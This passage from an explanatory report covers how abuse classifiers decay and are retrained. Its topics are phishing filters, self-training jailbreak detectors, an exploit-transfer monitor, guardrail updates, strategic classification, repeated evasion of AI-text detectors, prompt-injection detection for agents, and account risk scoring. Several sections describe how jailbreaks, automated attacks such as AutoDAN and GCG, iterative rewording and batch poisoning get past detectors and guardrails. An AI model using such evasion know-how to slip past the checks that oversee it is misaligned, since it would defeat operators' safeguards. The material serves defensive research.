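| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 19.7% |

Fernando and Komninos say that phishing links evolved to evade detection, but they did not test this explanation, and the false positives suggest that it is incomplete. The false positive rate roughly doubled between 2016 and 2019, so harmless links must have looked different too, and nobody designs those to evade a phishing filter. The data for different years also come from several separate collections, which people may have gathered in different ways. Fernando and Komninos also trained and tested the random forest on earlier and later parts of the same collection, using three collections that each spanned one to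 three years. It still detected between 93.9% and 96.5% of phishing links. The features in those collections were not the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a change of source explains some of the drop in the table. It is unknown how much of the rest is due to natural drift and how much to adversarial drift.

The same study also tested a way to repair the old classifier without retraining it. The method measures how far each address lies from known phishing and harmless addresses, and reverses the classifier's verdict if the address is closer to the other group. With this repair, the 2016 classifier detected 74% to 75% of phishing links in each of the three later years, with false positive rates between 9% and 20%. This recovers about half of what the classifier had lost, but a filter that flags one harmless link in ten would be unusable for most purposes.

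### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

The usual remedy for decay is to retrain on recent messages, but somebody has to label them first. Piet and colleagues tested whether the detector could supply the labels itself. Their method, self-training, works as follows:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector learns from them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week as a jailbreak or as harmless.
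3. These prompts join the training set, and their labels count as correct although nobody has checked them.
4. A new detector learns from the whole set, old and new, and labels the next week's prompts.

A detector can learn to catch new kinds of jailbreaks by retraining on its own labels, but only as long as each generation of jailbreaks overlaps with the one before. Suppose the jailbreaks in the first month all have feature A, and a few weeks later some have both A and a new feature B. The detector labels these correctly because they have A, and after retraining, B counts as evidence too. The next version can then catch jailbreaks that have B but not A. If jailbreaks arrive with neither feature, the detector labels them harmless, and the next version learns that they are harmless.

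For comparison, Piet and colleagues trained one detector only on the first month's data and another on every week's prompts, all labelled by people. They call that much labelling infeasible in practice, but the second detector's performance is the best that weekly retraining could achieve.

| Training | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
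| Weekly retraining with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4.2% to 0.3%, and did as well as retraining on human labels. Over ten runs of this comparison, the detection rate was uncertain by about 2 percentage points without retraining and by less than 0.1 with either kind of retraining. In the last month of data, the detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.7% with self-training, even when it retrained only once a month.

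### Where self-training fails

The method depends on having enough human labels at the start. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, the self-trained detector could not get its false positive rate down to 0.1%. The table gives this detector's detection rate at higher false positive rates.

| False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels, weekly | Own labels, monthly | Own labels, every two months | Human labels, every two months |
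|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Retraining every two months on human labels was nearly as good as retraining every week. When the detector retrained on its own labels, it improved only with weekly updates, and only at the stricter false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, it did worse than a detector that was never updated. These experiments ran only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but the large gain in the main comparison did not appear. Longer gaps between updates do harm because the detector then has to label prompts that are less like anything it has learned.

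Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computing time by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. With half of the data, the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, and with a tenth of the data it fell to 96.8%. Both rates are below the 98.0% the detector achieved without retraining. Choosing uncertain prompts makes sense when people supply the labels, because a classifier can learn the most from them. In self-training, however, the classifier supplies the labels itself and is most likely to get these prompts wrong.

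How well self-training works also depends on the detector. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, went from 93.5% without retraining to only 94.6% with its own labels. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of the larger model, self-training lowered the rate from 96.4% to 95.6%. With human labels, both detectors reached at least 99.7%. An operator therefore can't assume from the main result that a different detector would keep itself up to date.

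Self-training also depends on how common jailbreaks are. In the dataset, one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so a detector with a 99.7% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate assigns about 200 correct jailbreak labels for every wrong one. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the same error rates would produce about ten wrong jailbreak labels for every correct one, and most of the jailbreak examples used to train the next detector would be harmless prompts. The rate in real traffic may well be closer to one in 10,000 than to one in six, and self-training would then need a much stricter rule for accepting its own labels.

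The self-trained detector failed most clearly on kinds of attack it had never seen. Piet and colleagues generated 2,800 prompts with AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that search for text that makes a model comply. People wrote the jailbreaks in the dataset, which contains nothing like these prompts. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. The experiment ended there, but in a live system the detector would have added the ones it missed to its training set as harmless examples.

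### Testing what a prompt does

For such cases Piet and colleagues built a second monitor, which tests a prompt's effect on a model rather than its wording. The monitor first checks the chatbot's answer with OpenAI's moderation classifier and drops the case if the classifier finds nothing harmful, to limit how many prompts it has to test. Otherwise a language model splits the prompt into the exploit and the request, correctly about 95% of the time. The monitor then combines the exploit with each of ten other harmful requests, one for each of ten types of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

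A universal jailbreak produces a variety of harms, unlike other prompts with harmful answers. A long violent story may get a violent answer whatever request follows it, but all ten answers will contain the same type of harm. An ordinary harmful request that the model answered once contains no exploit that works on other requests, so the model will usually refuse the other ten.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar jailbreaks, but the monitor caught about five times as many of the automated attacks (51% for AutoDAN and 79% for GCG). The monitor's accuracy stayed constant over the ten months, according to Piet and colleagues. Rewording an exploit does not help against this test as long as the exploit still works.

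The monitor cannot stop a harmful answer because it needs that answer as input, and it misses jailbreaks that work for only one request. It also relies on a text moderation classifier, which can itself go out of date. Adding the monitor's labels to those of the self-trained detector raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, so the gain on familiar jailbreaks is negligible. Piet and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly for drawing human analysts' attention to new kinds of attack, whose examples can then go into the detector's training set.

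### When to retrain, and on what

Weekly retraining is wasteful if nothing has changed. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, used disagreement among classifiers as the signal to retrain. Their five classifiers looked for spam blogs, each using a different part of the page: its words, its character sequences, its outgoing links, the visible text of its links, or its formatting tags. For any two classifiers i and j they calculated:

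agreement between i and j = number of blogs that both label the same ÷ number of blogs

Measuring how often classifiers agree can reveal drift without true labels. A spammer is unlikely to change every part of a page at once, so a new trick should mislead some of the classifiers and reduce their agreement with the others.

One study trained five classifiers on 1,400 blogs from 2005, then ran them on 1,500 blogs from 2006, checking agreement between pairs of classifiers after every hundred. Agreement between the word and tag classifiers fell from 76% to 69.5% on the newer blogs. Whenever a pair fell below 95% of its original agreement, the system retrained one or both members, using the joint verdict of all five as the label. Accuracy was 93% without any retraining. Retraining all five after every batch took 65 retrainings and raised accuracy to 95.1%. Retraining only the classifier that most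 often disagreed took about seven retrainings and raised it to 94.9%. With human labels instead of the joint verdict, the two methods reached 96.4% and 95.1%.

The saving is real, but we can learn little from the experiment about how fast spam changes. The 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already filtered out some spam, while the 2006 blogs came from a source without such a filter. Part of the difference between the years therefore comes from the sampling, and the researchers did not separate natural from adversarial drift in the rest. They also shuffled the newer blogs, so the classifiers were tested on one abrupt change followed by a stable stream. The researchers note that classifiers can all give the same wrong label.

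A recent industry system leaves more of the decision to people. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail, a classifier that screens an AI model's inputs and outputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has kept it up to date since April 2026. When staff confirm a new kind of threat, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 similar training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the guardrail retrains from scratch on a selection of these together with its existing data. This takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of them human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process.

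Fifteen new threats needed an update between April and June 2026, and the system dealt with 14 of them. Some were familiar requests in an unfamiliar style, and others were new subjects. On one new subject, help with gambling, the March 2026 guardrail caught 43% of the harmful prompts. On a new style of role-play it caught 97%, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in that style. After the updates it caught about 98% or more in both cases, with fewer than 2% false positives. Scores on six standard safety tests hardly changed, so they would not have revealed that the guardrail was out of date. The figures come from the company's researchers and their university partners, who picked threats that had already slipped through. They show how badly a classifier can do on something new, but not how quickly its performance declines across all traffic.

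The choice of training examples also mattered. When Ming and colleagues used only the examples that the old guardrail got wrong or was unsure about, the F1 score on the new threat was 8 to 9 points lower (out of 100) than with a mixture that included easy ones. The system had checked the labels on these examples, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole loss. The difficult examples were mostly of one class, harmful for gambling and harmless for role-play, and training on them alone skewed the guardrail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack had found something similar in email. Updating a filter with only new spam led to more mistakes on legitimate mail, and updating it with only new legitimate mail had the opposite effect. An operator who adds every reported abuse to the training set, but no recent harmless messages, may run into this problem.

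A classifier can, in principle, retrain itself without human help. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail that updates itself on prompts that look unlike its training data, and reports that it learned to stop new jailbreaks without forgetting what it had already learned. Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats. It came fairly close to their system on the new styles, but on two of the new subjects it detected nothing unusual in the prompts, so it never updated. Like the self-trained jailbreak detector, it could not learn from prompts it failed to detect. Ming and colleagues' own system searches for unfamiliar subjects automatically, but a person has to confirm each one before the guardrail retrains. They keep this step because it makes it harder for an attacker to feed the guardrail misleading examples.

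## What happens when attackers answer every update?

Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week, but they assumed that attackers did not know it existed. Attackers who know about a classifier can test each new version and reword their messages until they get through. They have time for many attempts because the classifier doesn't change between updates. Updates are slow by comparison, and even Sangfor's automated process takes most of a day. By the time a retrained classifier goes into service, attackers may have stopped using the wording it learned to detect.

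### The defender moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this order of moves as a game. Its opening example is a school that selects applicants by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with unread books. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees the classifier and may alter the input before Jury classifies it, at a cost that both players know. Economists call this a Stackelberg competition, a game in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. Jury must choose a classifier that is still accurate after Contestant's best response.

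Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus a deduction for altering the input, so Contestant alters an input only if the deduction is less than 2. Suppose the email provider's filter is right about every email in its original wording, with a threshold at a total of 1.4, and that the deduction is 1 for each point by which a sender lowers the total. A spammer whose email has a total of 3.0 lowers it by 1.6 to reach the inbox. If the provider moves the threshold to −0.6, the spammer would have to lower the total by 3.6 and gives up. But a harmless email with a total of 0 now goes to the junk folder too, unless its sender rewords it to lower the total by 0.6. In the game the sender does this, because every Contestant wants to be accepted and knows the classifier. People who write ordinary emails rarely think about the filter, so in practice a provider that lowers the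 threshold to anticipate evasion will junk more harmless mail.

How well Jury can do depends on the cost of changing an input. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for separable costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new input and a value for the old one. For costs in general, they prove that even coming close to the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding a classifier that only has to be better than its close neighbours. No efficient method can do this in general unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

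Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malware, for instance, is expensive because the link is the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even if spammers gamed it only a little, and even if the cost estimates were only roughly right. They consider secrecy a weaker defence because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the classifier's decisions.

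### When does retraining settle down?

Operators do not publish one classifier and leave it at that. They retrain, attackers respond, and they retrain again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, ask whether this ever ends. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an operator uses a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining then follows the rule:

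θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it provokes gives back the same model.

Stability depends on how strongly attackers respond to each update, as a single word in a spam filter shows. Suppose the best weight for "prize" is 2.4 when the filter ignores the word. For each point of weight the filter gives it, spammers avoid the word enough to lower the best weight by k points. If the current weight is w, retraining will therefore change it to 2.4 − k × w. The table shows the weight for three values of k.

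| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| First retraining | 1.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Second retraining | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Third retraining | 1.5 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Fourth retraining | 1.65 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

With the weak response, each swing is half as large as the last, and the weight approaches 1.6. At k = 1, the filter alternates forever between relying on the word and ignoring it. With a stronger response, the swings grow, and every retraining increases the filter's error on the spam that arrives next.

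The general condition has the same form. Perdomo and colleagues call the response ε-sensitive if:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. If ε is small, a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum and β describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. If the response is stronger than that, or the loss does not have the required shape, convergence is not guaranteed, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge.

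Modern text classifiers do not meet these conditions, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the theory so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The theory also assumes that D is fixed, so the same model must produce the same data whenever it is used. This is a more serious problem for adversarial drift. Spammers who have acquired a language model since last year will respond differently to last year's filter, so a contest that had settled down can start again.

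A stable model also may not be the best one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, forecasting a coin flip changes the chance of heads. That chance is ½ + μx + εθx, where x is a known feature equal to 1 or −1, and the forecast is ½ + θx. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is 1, the stable forecast is 75%, and the coin comes up heads 75% of the time. The best forecast is 83%. It is badly calibrated, since heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but it makes the coin more predictable and so has a slightly lower error (0.183 against 0.188). Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two solutions are close together under assumptions similar to those above. Without such assumptions, a filter that no longer changes when the provider retrains it may still miss a lot of spam.

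### Three rounds of evasion and retraining

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) simulated repeated rounds of evasion and retraining with detectors of AI-written text. They took human-written abstracts of scientific papers from 2020 and had a language model write a counterpart to each. Their supervised detector was a small language model trained on labelled examples to tell human-written sentences from AI-written ones. In each round, an evader rewrote the AI-written text to get past a released detector. The researchers then retrained the supervised detector on correctly labelled AI-written text from all earlier rounds before testing it on new rewrites.

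The first-round rewrites targeted a different detector, the commercial Pangram. Its detection rate fell from 96% on ordinary AI-written abstracts to 27% on the rewrites. Ren and colleagues could not retrain Pangram, so it was not part of the later rounds. The table compares it with their own detectors in the third and last round. One of these used test-time adaptation, which adjusts a detector using the unlabelled texts it receives in use. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of human texts that the detector labels as human, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

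| Detector | Text it faced | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy | Human text marked as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | ordinary AI text | 96% | 98% | 0% |
| Pangram | rewrites aimed at Pangram | 27% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Supervised, retrained | third-round rewrites | 49.2% | 69.3% | 10.6% |
| With test-time adaptation | third-round rewrites | 99% | 94.4% | 10.2% |

The retrained detector missed half of the new rewrites even though it had learned from the earlier ones. Test-time adaptation caught nearly all of them at about the same false positive rate, so the improvement did not come from simply flagging more text. Both rates are for single sentences, while Pangram classified whole abstracts. A 10% false positive rate would still be far too high to justify accusing anyone.

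Retraining did make evasion harder. The evader needed 10 attempts to find rewrites that got past Pangram, 15 in the next round against the supervised detector, and 35 in the last. In a language-model comparison of a sample of 100 abstracts, the rewrites mostly kept the content of the originals. One set had more omissions and invented details, but these did not explain why the texts evaded detection.

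Changes that aren't tailored to the detector do much less damage. Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on unaltered AI-written text from RAID, a public benchmark, and tested them on versions with standard alterations. The supervised detector still caught 98% of paraphrased texts and 99% of texts with synonyms substituted, so test-time adaptation, which caught 98% and 95%, didn't help. Adaptation helped a lot only against lookalike characters, where it raised the average detection rate from 60% to 100%. The supervised detector's rate on those texts varied from 10% to 100% over five runs. A classifier that catches a fixed set of paraphrases may therefore still miss text that someone keeps rewriting until it evades detection.

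### Why a batch gives evaders away

Test-time adaptation works because many evaders write alike. Ren and colleagues mention a *New York Times* report about two professors who asked students to admit to forbidden AI use. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that students had used AI to write the apologies too, although the phrase would have proved nothing in a single reply.

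Suppose a phrase appears in 0.5% of texts known to be written by people, and in 5% of the texts that arrive this week. If human writing has not changed, people wrote at most a tenth of this week's texts that contain the phrase. The rest must have another source, even if each looks harmless by itself and nobody has labelled any of them.

A detector can do this for all features at once. It needs a set of texts that are certainly human and a batch of unlabelled ones, and it solves the following problem:

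minimise the share of the batch that the detector labels human, subject to: it labels every known human text human

The share of the batch that the detector labels human consists of the human texts and any AI-written texts it misses. The human texts resemble the known ones, so the condition forces the detector to label them human too. The detector can therefore reduce the share only by catching more of the AI-written texts. Training it this way requires no information about how the evader works or how much of the batch is AI-written. In practice, the method Ren and colleagues used alternates between estimating how much of the batch is human and training the detector to label the rest as AI-written.

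Unlike self-training, which relies on the old classifier's predictions, test-time adaptation starts from texts known to be human-written. It also reverses the order of moves, because the detector adjusts after the evader has committed to a wording. Ren and colleagues also got good results from a method that makes small, continual adjustments as texts arrive by training the detector to fill in missing words in them.

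The argument assumes that some classifier can separate the two kinds of text. This was true for AI-written abstracts, where detectors trained on data from the right source were almost always correct, even about single sentences. Nobody has shown the same for misuse of AI models, where users can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

### New models and changing human writing

Detectors also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. Soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues had it write counterparts to 100 human abstracts. Pangram classed only 34% of these as wholly or partly AI-written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. At the time, Pangram reported a detection rate of 99.5% on GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference, which may come from the length of the texts or from their instructions to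 the model. Pangram's detection rate in their tests rose sharply after an update in May.

Their own supervised detectors had the same weakness. One trained on output from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the abstracts written by gpt-oss-120b. Detectors carried over better between models with similar styles, such as those in Google's Gemini family. When the batch included unlabelled text from the new model, the detection rate was close to or better than that of a detector trained on that model.

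The researchers had to measure change in human writing with texts from before language models, because nobody can be sure who wrote a text from 2025. They trained detectors as if 2010 were the last year with reliably human text. The supervised detector marked 14% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 27% of those from 2020. A common method for estimating the AI-written share of a collection gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was practically zero in both years. This drift harms innocent writers, whereas new models and deliberate evasion mainly lower the detection rate.

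Test-time adaptation can handle this case by swapping roles, so that AI-written texts are the known class and the detector learns the human class from the batch. Its false positive rate stayed at about 10% from 2010 to 2020, while the rate for a version that also used labelled human text from 2010 rose from 9% to 14%. But the version with the steady rate caught less AI-written text than the supervised detector did. Ren and colleagues did not test a detector while human and AI writing were both changing, which an operator in 2026 has to expect.

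### What the batch must contain

In the contest over three rounds, 75% of the sentences in the batch were AI-written. Ren and colleagues also varied the number of rewritten sentences in a batch that held 5,000 human sentences and 15,000 ordinary AI-written ones. They found that a relatively small number was enough for the detector to learn the new style. But misuse is usually much rarer than AI-written text was in these batches. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 20,000 contains about two harmful messages, which is too few to reveal a shared style. An operator could collect a larger batch over several months, but by then the attackers may have changed their wording again.

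The 99% also depends on when the researchers measured it. The batch stayed fixed while the evader searched for rewrites that would defeat the adaptive detector, and the evader succeeded every time. The researchers then added the successful rewrites to the batch, let the detector adapt and measured its detection rate. The 99% therefore applies when the detector adapts last. Ren and colleagues believe their setup favours the evader, since a detector that changes constantly should be harder to search against. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not test an evader who deliberately varies the style from one text to the next, which would weaken the common pattern that adaptation needs.

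The known human texts also have to match the human texts in the batch. On RAID, detectors trained on human abstracts and tested on news articles recognised only 13% of the human articles without adaptation and 14% with it. The batch contained AI-written news but no human news, so the adaptive detector could not learn that news style is not a sign of AI. An operator who adapts a filter on traffic from a new product or country could have the same problem. Ren and colleagues add that attackers might poison the batch by sending texts meant to mislead the detector as it adapts.

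### Training on paraphrases in advance

A defender can also prepare for rewording before releasing a classifier. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) does this for AI agents, which read web pages and emails for a user. Attackers hide instructions in these pages, such as an instruction to send the attacker money. The detector scores every sentence and removes those above a threshold before the agent reads the page. Whether an instruction is malicious depends on what the user asked for, so the detector also measures how much each sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and the page, by comparing numerical representations of the text with and without that sentence.

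Liu and colleagues then trained the detector on a mixture of original and reworded attacks:

total loss = α × loss on reworded documents + (1 − α) × loss on original documents

With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and a higher α puts more emphasis on reworded attacks. They produced these attacks in two ways. First, they altered the numerical representation of a malicious sentence in the direction that misled the detector most. This targets the detector's weaknesses, but the altered numbers may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Second, they had a language model paraphrase the sentences without regard to the detector. These paraphrases are real text, but they are much weaker attacks than those of someone who responds to the detector.

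Both kinds of training made the detector more robust against attacks that adapted to it, and the plain paraphrases tended to work somewhat better. They also made the agent moderately less useful, because a stricter detector removes more harmless sentences that the agent needs. The trade-off between robustness and usefulness differed considerably between areas such as banking and travel, so a value of α that suits one service may be wrong for another.

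Like the stricter threshold in Hardt and colleagues' game, this defence anticipates the attacker's response. It is useful against attackers who paraphrase once and move on, and it requires more effort from the others. It is less likely to stop someone who keeps trying, since Ren and colleagues' supervised detector was trained on two rounds of genuine evasions and still missed half of the third.

Regular updates for natural drift do not replace this training. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that adapting to drift and resisting deliberate evasion are largely separate abilities in Android malware detectors. Over three years, only retraining on both new and deliberately evasive samples achieved both. However, updates do help against evasion. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) found that malware detectors became easier to evade as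 their training data aged, and that retraining on all the data up to the latest year reduced this loss but did not remove it.

### The limit on any update

All these defences work only if harmful and harmless text still differ. Ren and colleagues use the total variation distance to state how much a classifier can achieve with a given difference. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

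Let S be the set of texts that a classifier labels harmless. Write H(S) for the share of harmless texts that fall in S, and G(S) for the share of harmful texts that do. The classifier is right about a share H(S) of harmless texts and 1 − G(S) of harmful ones, so that:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [H(S) + 1 − G(S)] = ½ + ½ × [H(S) − G(S)]

The difference H(S) − G(S) cannot be larger than the total variation distance (TV), because TV is the largest such difference for any set. Therefore:

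balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) ÷ 2

The difference H(S) − G(S) is also the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If TV is 0.4, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 41% of harmful texts, however often its operator retrains it. If TV is 0, the detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate, so the filter does no better than flagging texts at random.

Attackers do not always reduce the distance between their messages and harmless ones by changing their wording. Before spammers adopted "invoice attached", the phrase occurred in 2% of harmless emails and 1% of spam. A filter that used only this phrase could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 50.5%. Once half of all spam contained it, the limit rose to 74%, because a filter could learn to treat the phrase as a sign of spam. To make spam indistinguishable from harmless mail, the spammers would have had to use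 the phrase in exactly 2% of their emails and match harmless mail in every other respect.

The limit applies to the information the classifier receives, so headers or an account's history may still distinguish messages with identical wording. A phishing email must also keep its link, but AI-written text does not have to differ from human writing in any particular way. Ren and colleagues leave open whether AI and human writing will converge as language models improve and people pick up habits from the AI-written text they read.

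## How are scores from many messages combined?

How much a cumulative risk score reveals about an account depends on the rule that combines the scores of its messages.

### Six rules and two accounts

Suppose two accounts have each sent six messages. The steady account's messages all score 0.6. The late starter's first four score 0.1 and its last two score 0.9.

The table applies six common rules to both accounts. In the formulas, sᵢ is the score of message i, and n is the number of messages. The log-likelihood ratio ℓᵢ is the natural logarithm of the score's probability for an abusive account divided by its probability for a harmless one. If the operator has calibrated the scores on equal numbers of messages from abusive and harmless accounts, then ℓᵢ = ln(sᵢ ÷ (1 − sᵢ)). This is 0.41 for a score of 0.6, 2.20 for 0.9 and −2.20 for 0.1.

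| Rule | Formula | Steady account | Late starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest sᵢ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average | (s₁ + … + sₙ) ÷ n | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Sum | s₁ + … + sₙ | 3.60 | 2.20 |
| Sum with exponential decay | Dᵢ = 0.5 × Dᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ | 2.43 | −4.39 |
| CUSUM | Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ) | 2.43 | 4.39 |

Three of the rules rank the steady account as riskier, and the other three pick the late starter.

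The maximum depends on only one message, so the steady account would still have 0.60 after six hundred messages. It also penalises frequent users, as any threshold for single messages does. The average does not reflect the amount of evidence, so six messages at 0.6 count the same as one. An abusive user can also lower the average by sending harmless messages.

A plain sum grows with the evidence, but every message counts as evidence of abuse, even one that scores 0.1. A harmless account with a hundred messages at 0.05 would reach 5.0, more than either account in the table. Exponential decay limits this by halving the weight of each earlier message whenever a new one arrives, but it also caps the total. If every message scores 0.6, the total can never exceed 1.2. A slower decay raises this cap, but only by counting old messages for longer.

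Log-likelihood ratios can be negative, so low scores count in an account's favour. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the messages, and the late starter's four innocent messages outweigh its two suspicious ones. Adding the scores this way is reasonable if the same person has used the account for the same purpose throughout. If someone stole the account after the fourth message, the first four are irrelevant. CUSUM is designed for this case. It never falls below zero, so a good record can't offset later suspicious messages. Operators compare it with the threshold after every message. If the late starter had sent its two suspicious messages first, CUSUM would have reached 4.39 before the innocent ones brought it back to zero.

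### Why log-likelihood ratios add

The rule for updating odds after a flag also works for a whole series of scores:

odds that the account is abusive = starting odds × P(s₁, …, sₙ | abusive) ÷ P(s₁, …, sₙ | harmless)

Suppose that, once we know which kind of account it is, one message's score tells us nothing more about the next. The probability of the whole series is then the product of the probabilities of the individual scores, for both kinds of account. The ratio of the two products is the product of the individual ratios, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

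ln(odds) = ln(starting odds) + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

A naive Bayes spam filter adds up scores for the words of an email in the same way. If one account in a thousand is abusive, the sum starts at ln(1/999), or −6.91. The steady account's six messages raise it to −4.48, which is only about a 1% chance of abuse. It would take 18 such messages to make abuse more likely than not.

No other rule that uses the same scores can find more abusive accounts at the same false positive rate. This follows from a theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933, and it requires the ratios to be correct. Getting correct ratios out of a classifier takes some care. A calibrated score already includes the prevalence in the data used for calibration, and the operator has to subtract it:

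ℓ = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) − ln(π ÷ (1 − π))

Here π is that prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, a score of 0.02 is not evidence either way, but its log-odds, ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98), are −3.9. An operator who adds up the uncorrected log-odds counts the low prevalence again with every message, so an abuser who sends many messages would look more innocent every day.

Most classifiers also estimate whether a message is harmful, not whether its sender is abusive, and abusive users send plenty of harmless messages. Suppose a tenth of their messages are harmful and harmless accounts send none. If a score is L times as probable for a harmful message as for a harmless one, it is only 0.1 × L + 0.9 times as probable for a message from an abusive account as for one from a harmless account. If the scores in the table are for messages, and the calibration data contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, a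 score of 0.9 adds 0.59 instead of 2.20, and a score of 0.1 subtracts only 0.09. The late starter's total becomes 0.80 and the steady account's 0.29. The ranking reverses because an abuser of this kind would be expected to send a few clearly suspicious messages among several innocent ones, as the late starter did.

### A million accounts

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are abusive, and each account sends 100 messages. The log-likelihood ratio of a message follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of +0.125 for abusive accounts and −0.125 for harmless ones. The standard deviation determines the means because, with means of ±μ and a standard deviation of σ, a value x is exp(2μx ÷ σ²) times as likely for an abusive account as for a harmless one. Since x is the log-likelihood ratio, this must equal exp(x), so μ must be σ² ÷ 2.

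A single message is weak evidence because its score has an AUROC of only 0.64. Over 100 messages, the mean of the total grows to ±12.5, but its standard deviation grows only to 5 because independent variation partly cancels out. The operator flags an account if its total exceeds 6.91, the point above which abuse is more likely than not. The table shows results for different numbers of messages.

| Messages per account | Abusive accounts found (of 1,000) | Harmless accounts flagged (of 999,000) |
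|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 13 |
| 50 | 426 | 99 |
| **100** | **868** | **52** |
| 200 | 995 | 3 |

By summing scores over 100 messages per account, the operator finds about 87% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags about 50 harmless ones, so 94% of the flags are correct. If it used the maximum score instead, with a threshold high enough to flag only 52 harmless accounts, it would find fewer than one of the 1,000 abusive accounts. The average would do as well as the sum, but only because every account has sent the same number of messages.

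The result depends heavily on the messages' ratios being independent. A nurse who asks a chatbot about overdoses, or a security researcher who asks about malware, may send many messages that look slightly suspicious for the same innocent reason. A correlation of just 0.01 between the ratios of any two messages from the same account would be hard to notice in pairs of messages, but it raises the standard deviation of the total from 5 to 7.1. The operator then flags about 3,000 harmless accounts instead of 52 and finds only 79% of the abusive ones.

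### Checking after every message

An operator will not want to wait for the hundredth message if the first forty already make abuse obvious. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for factory inspectors, who similarly wanted to examine as few items as possible before accepting or rejecting a batch. His sequential probability ratio test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches one of two fixed limits. An operator using it flags an account if the total reaches the upper limit A, clears it if the total reaches the lower limit B, and otherwise waits for another message.

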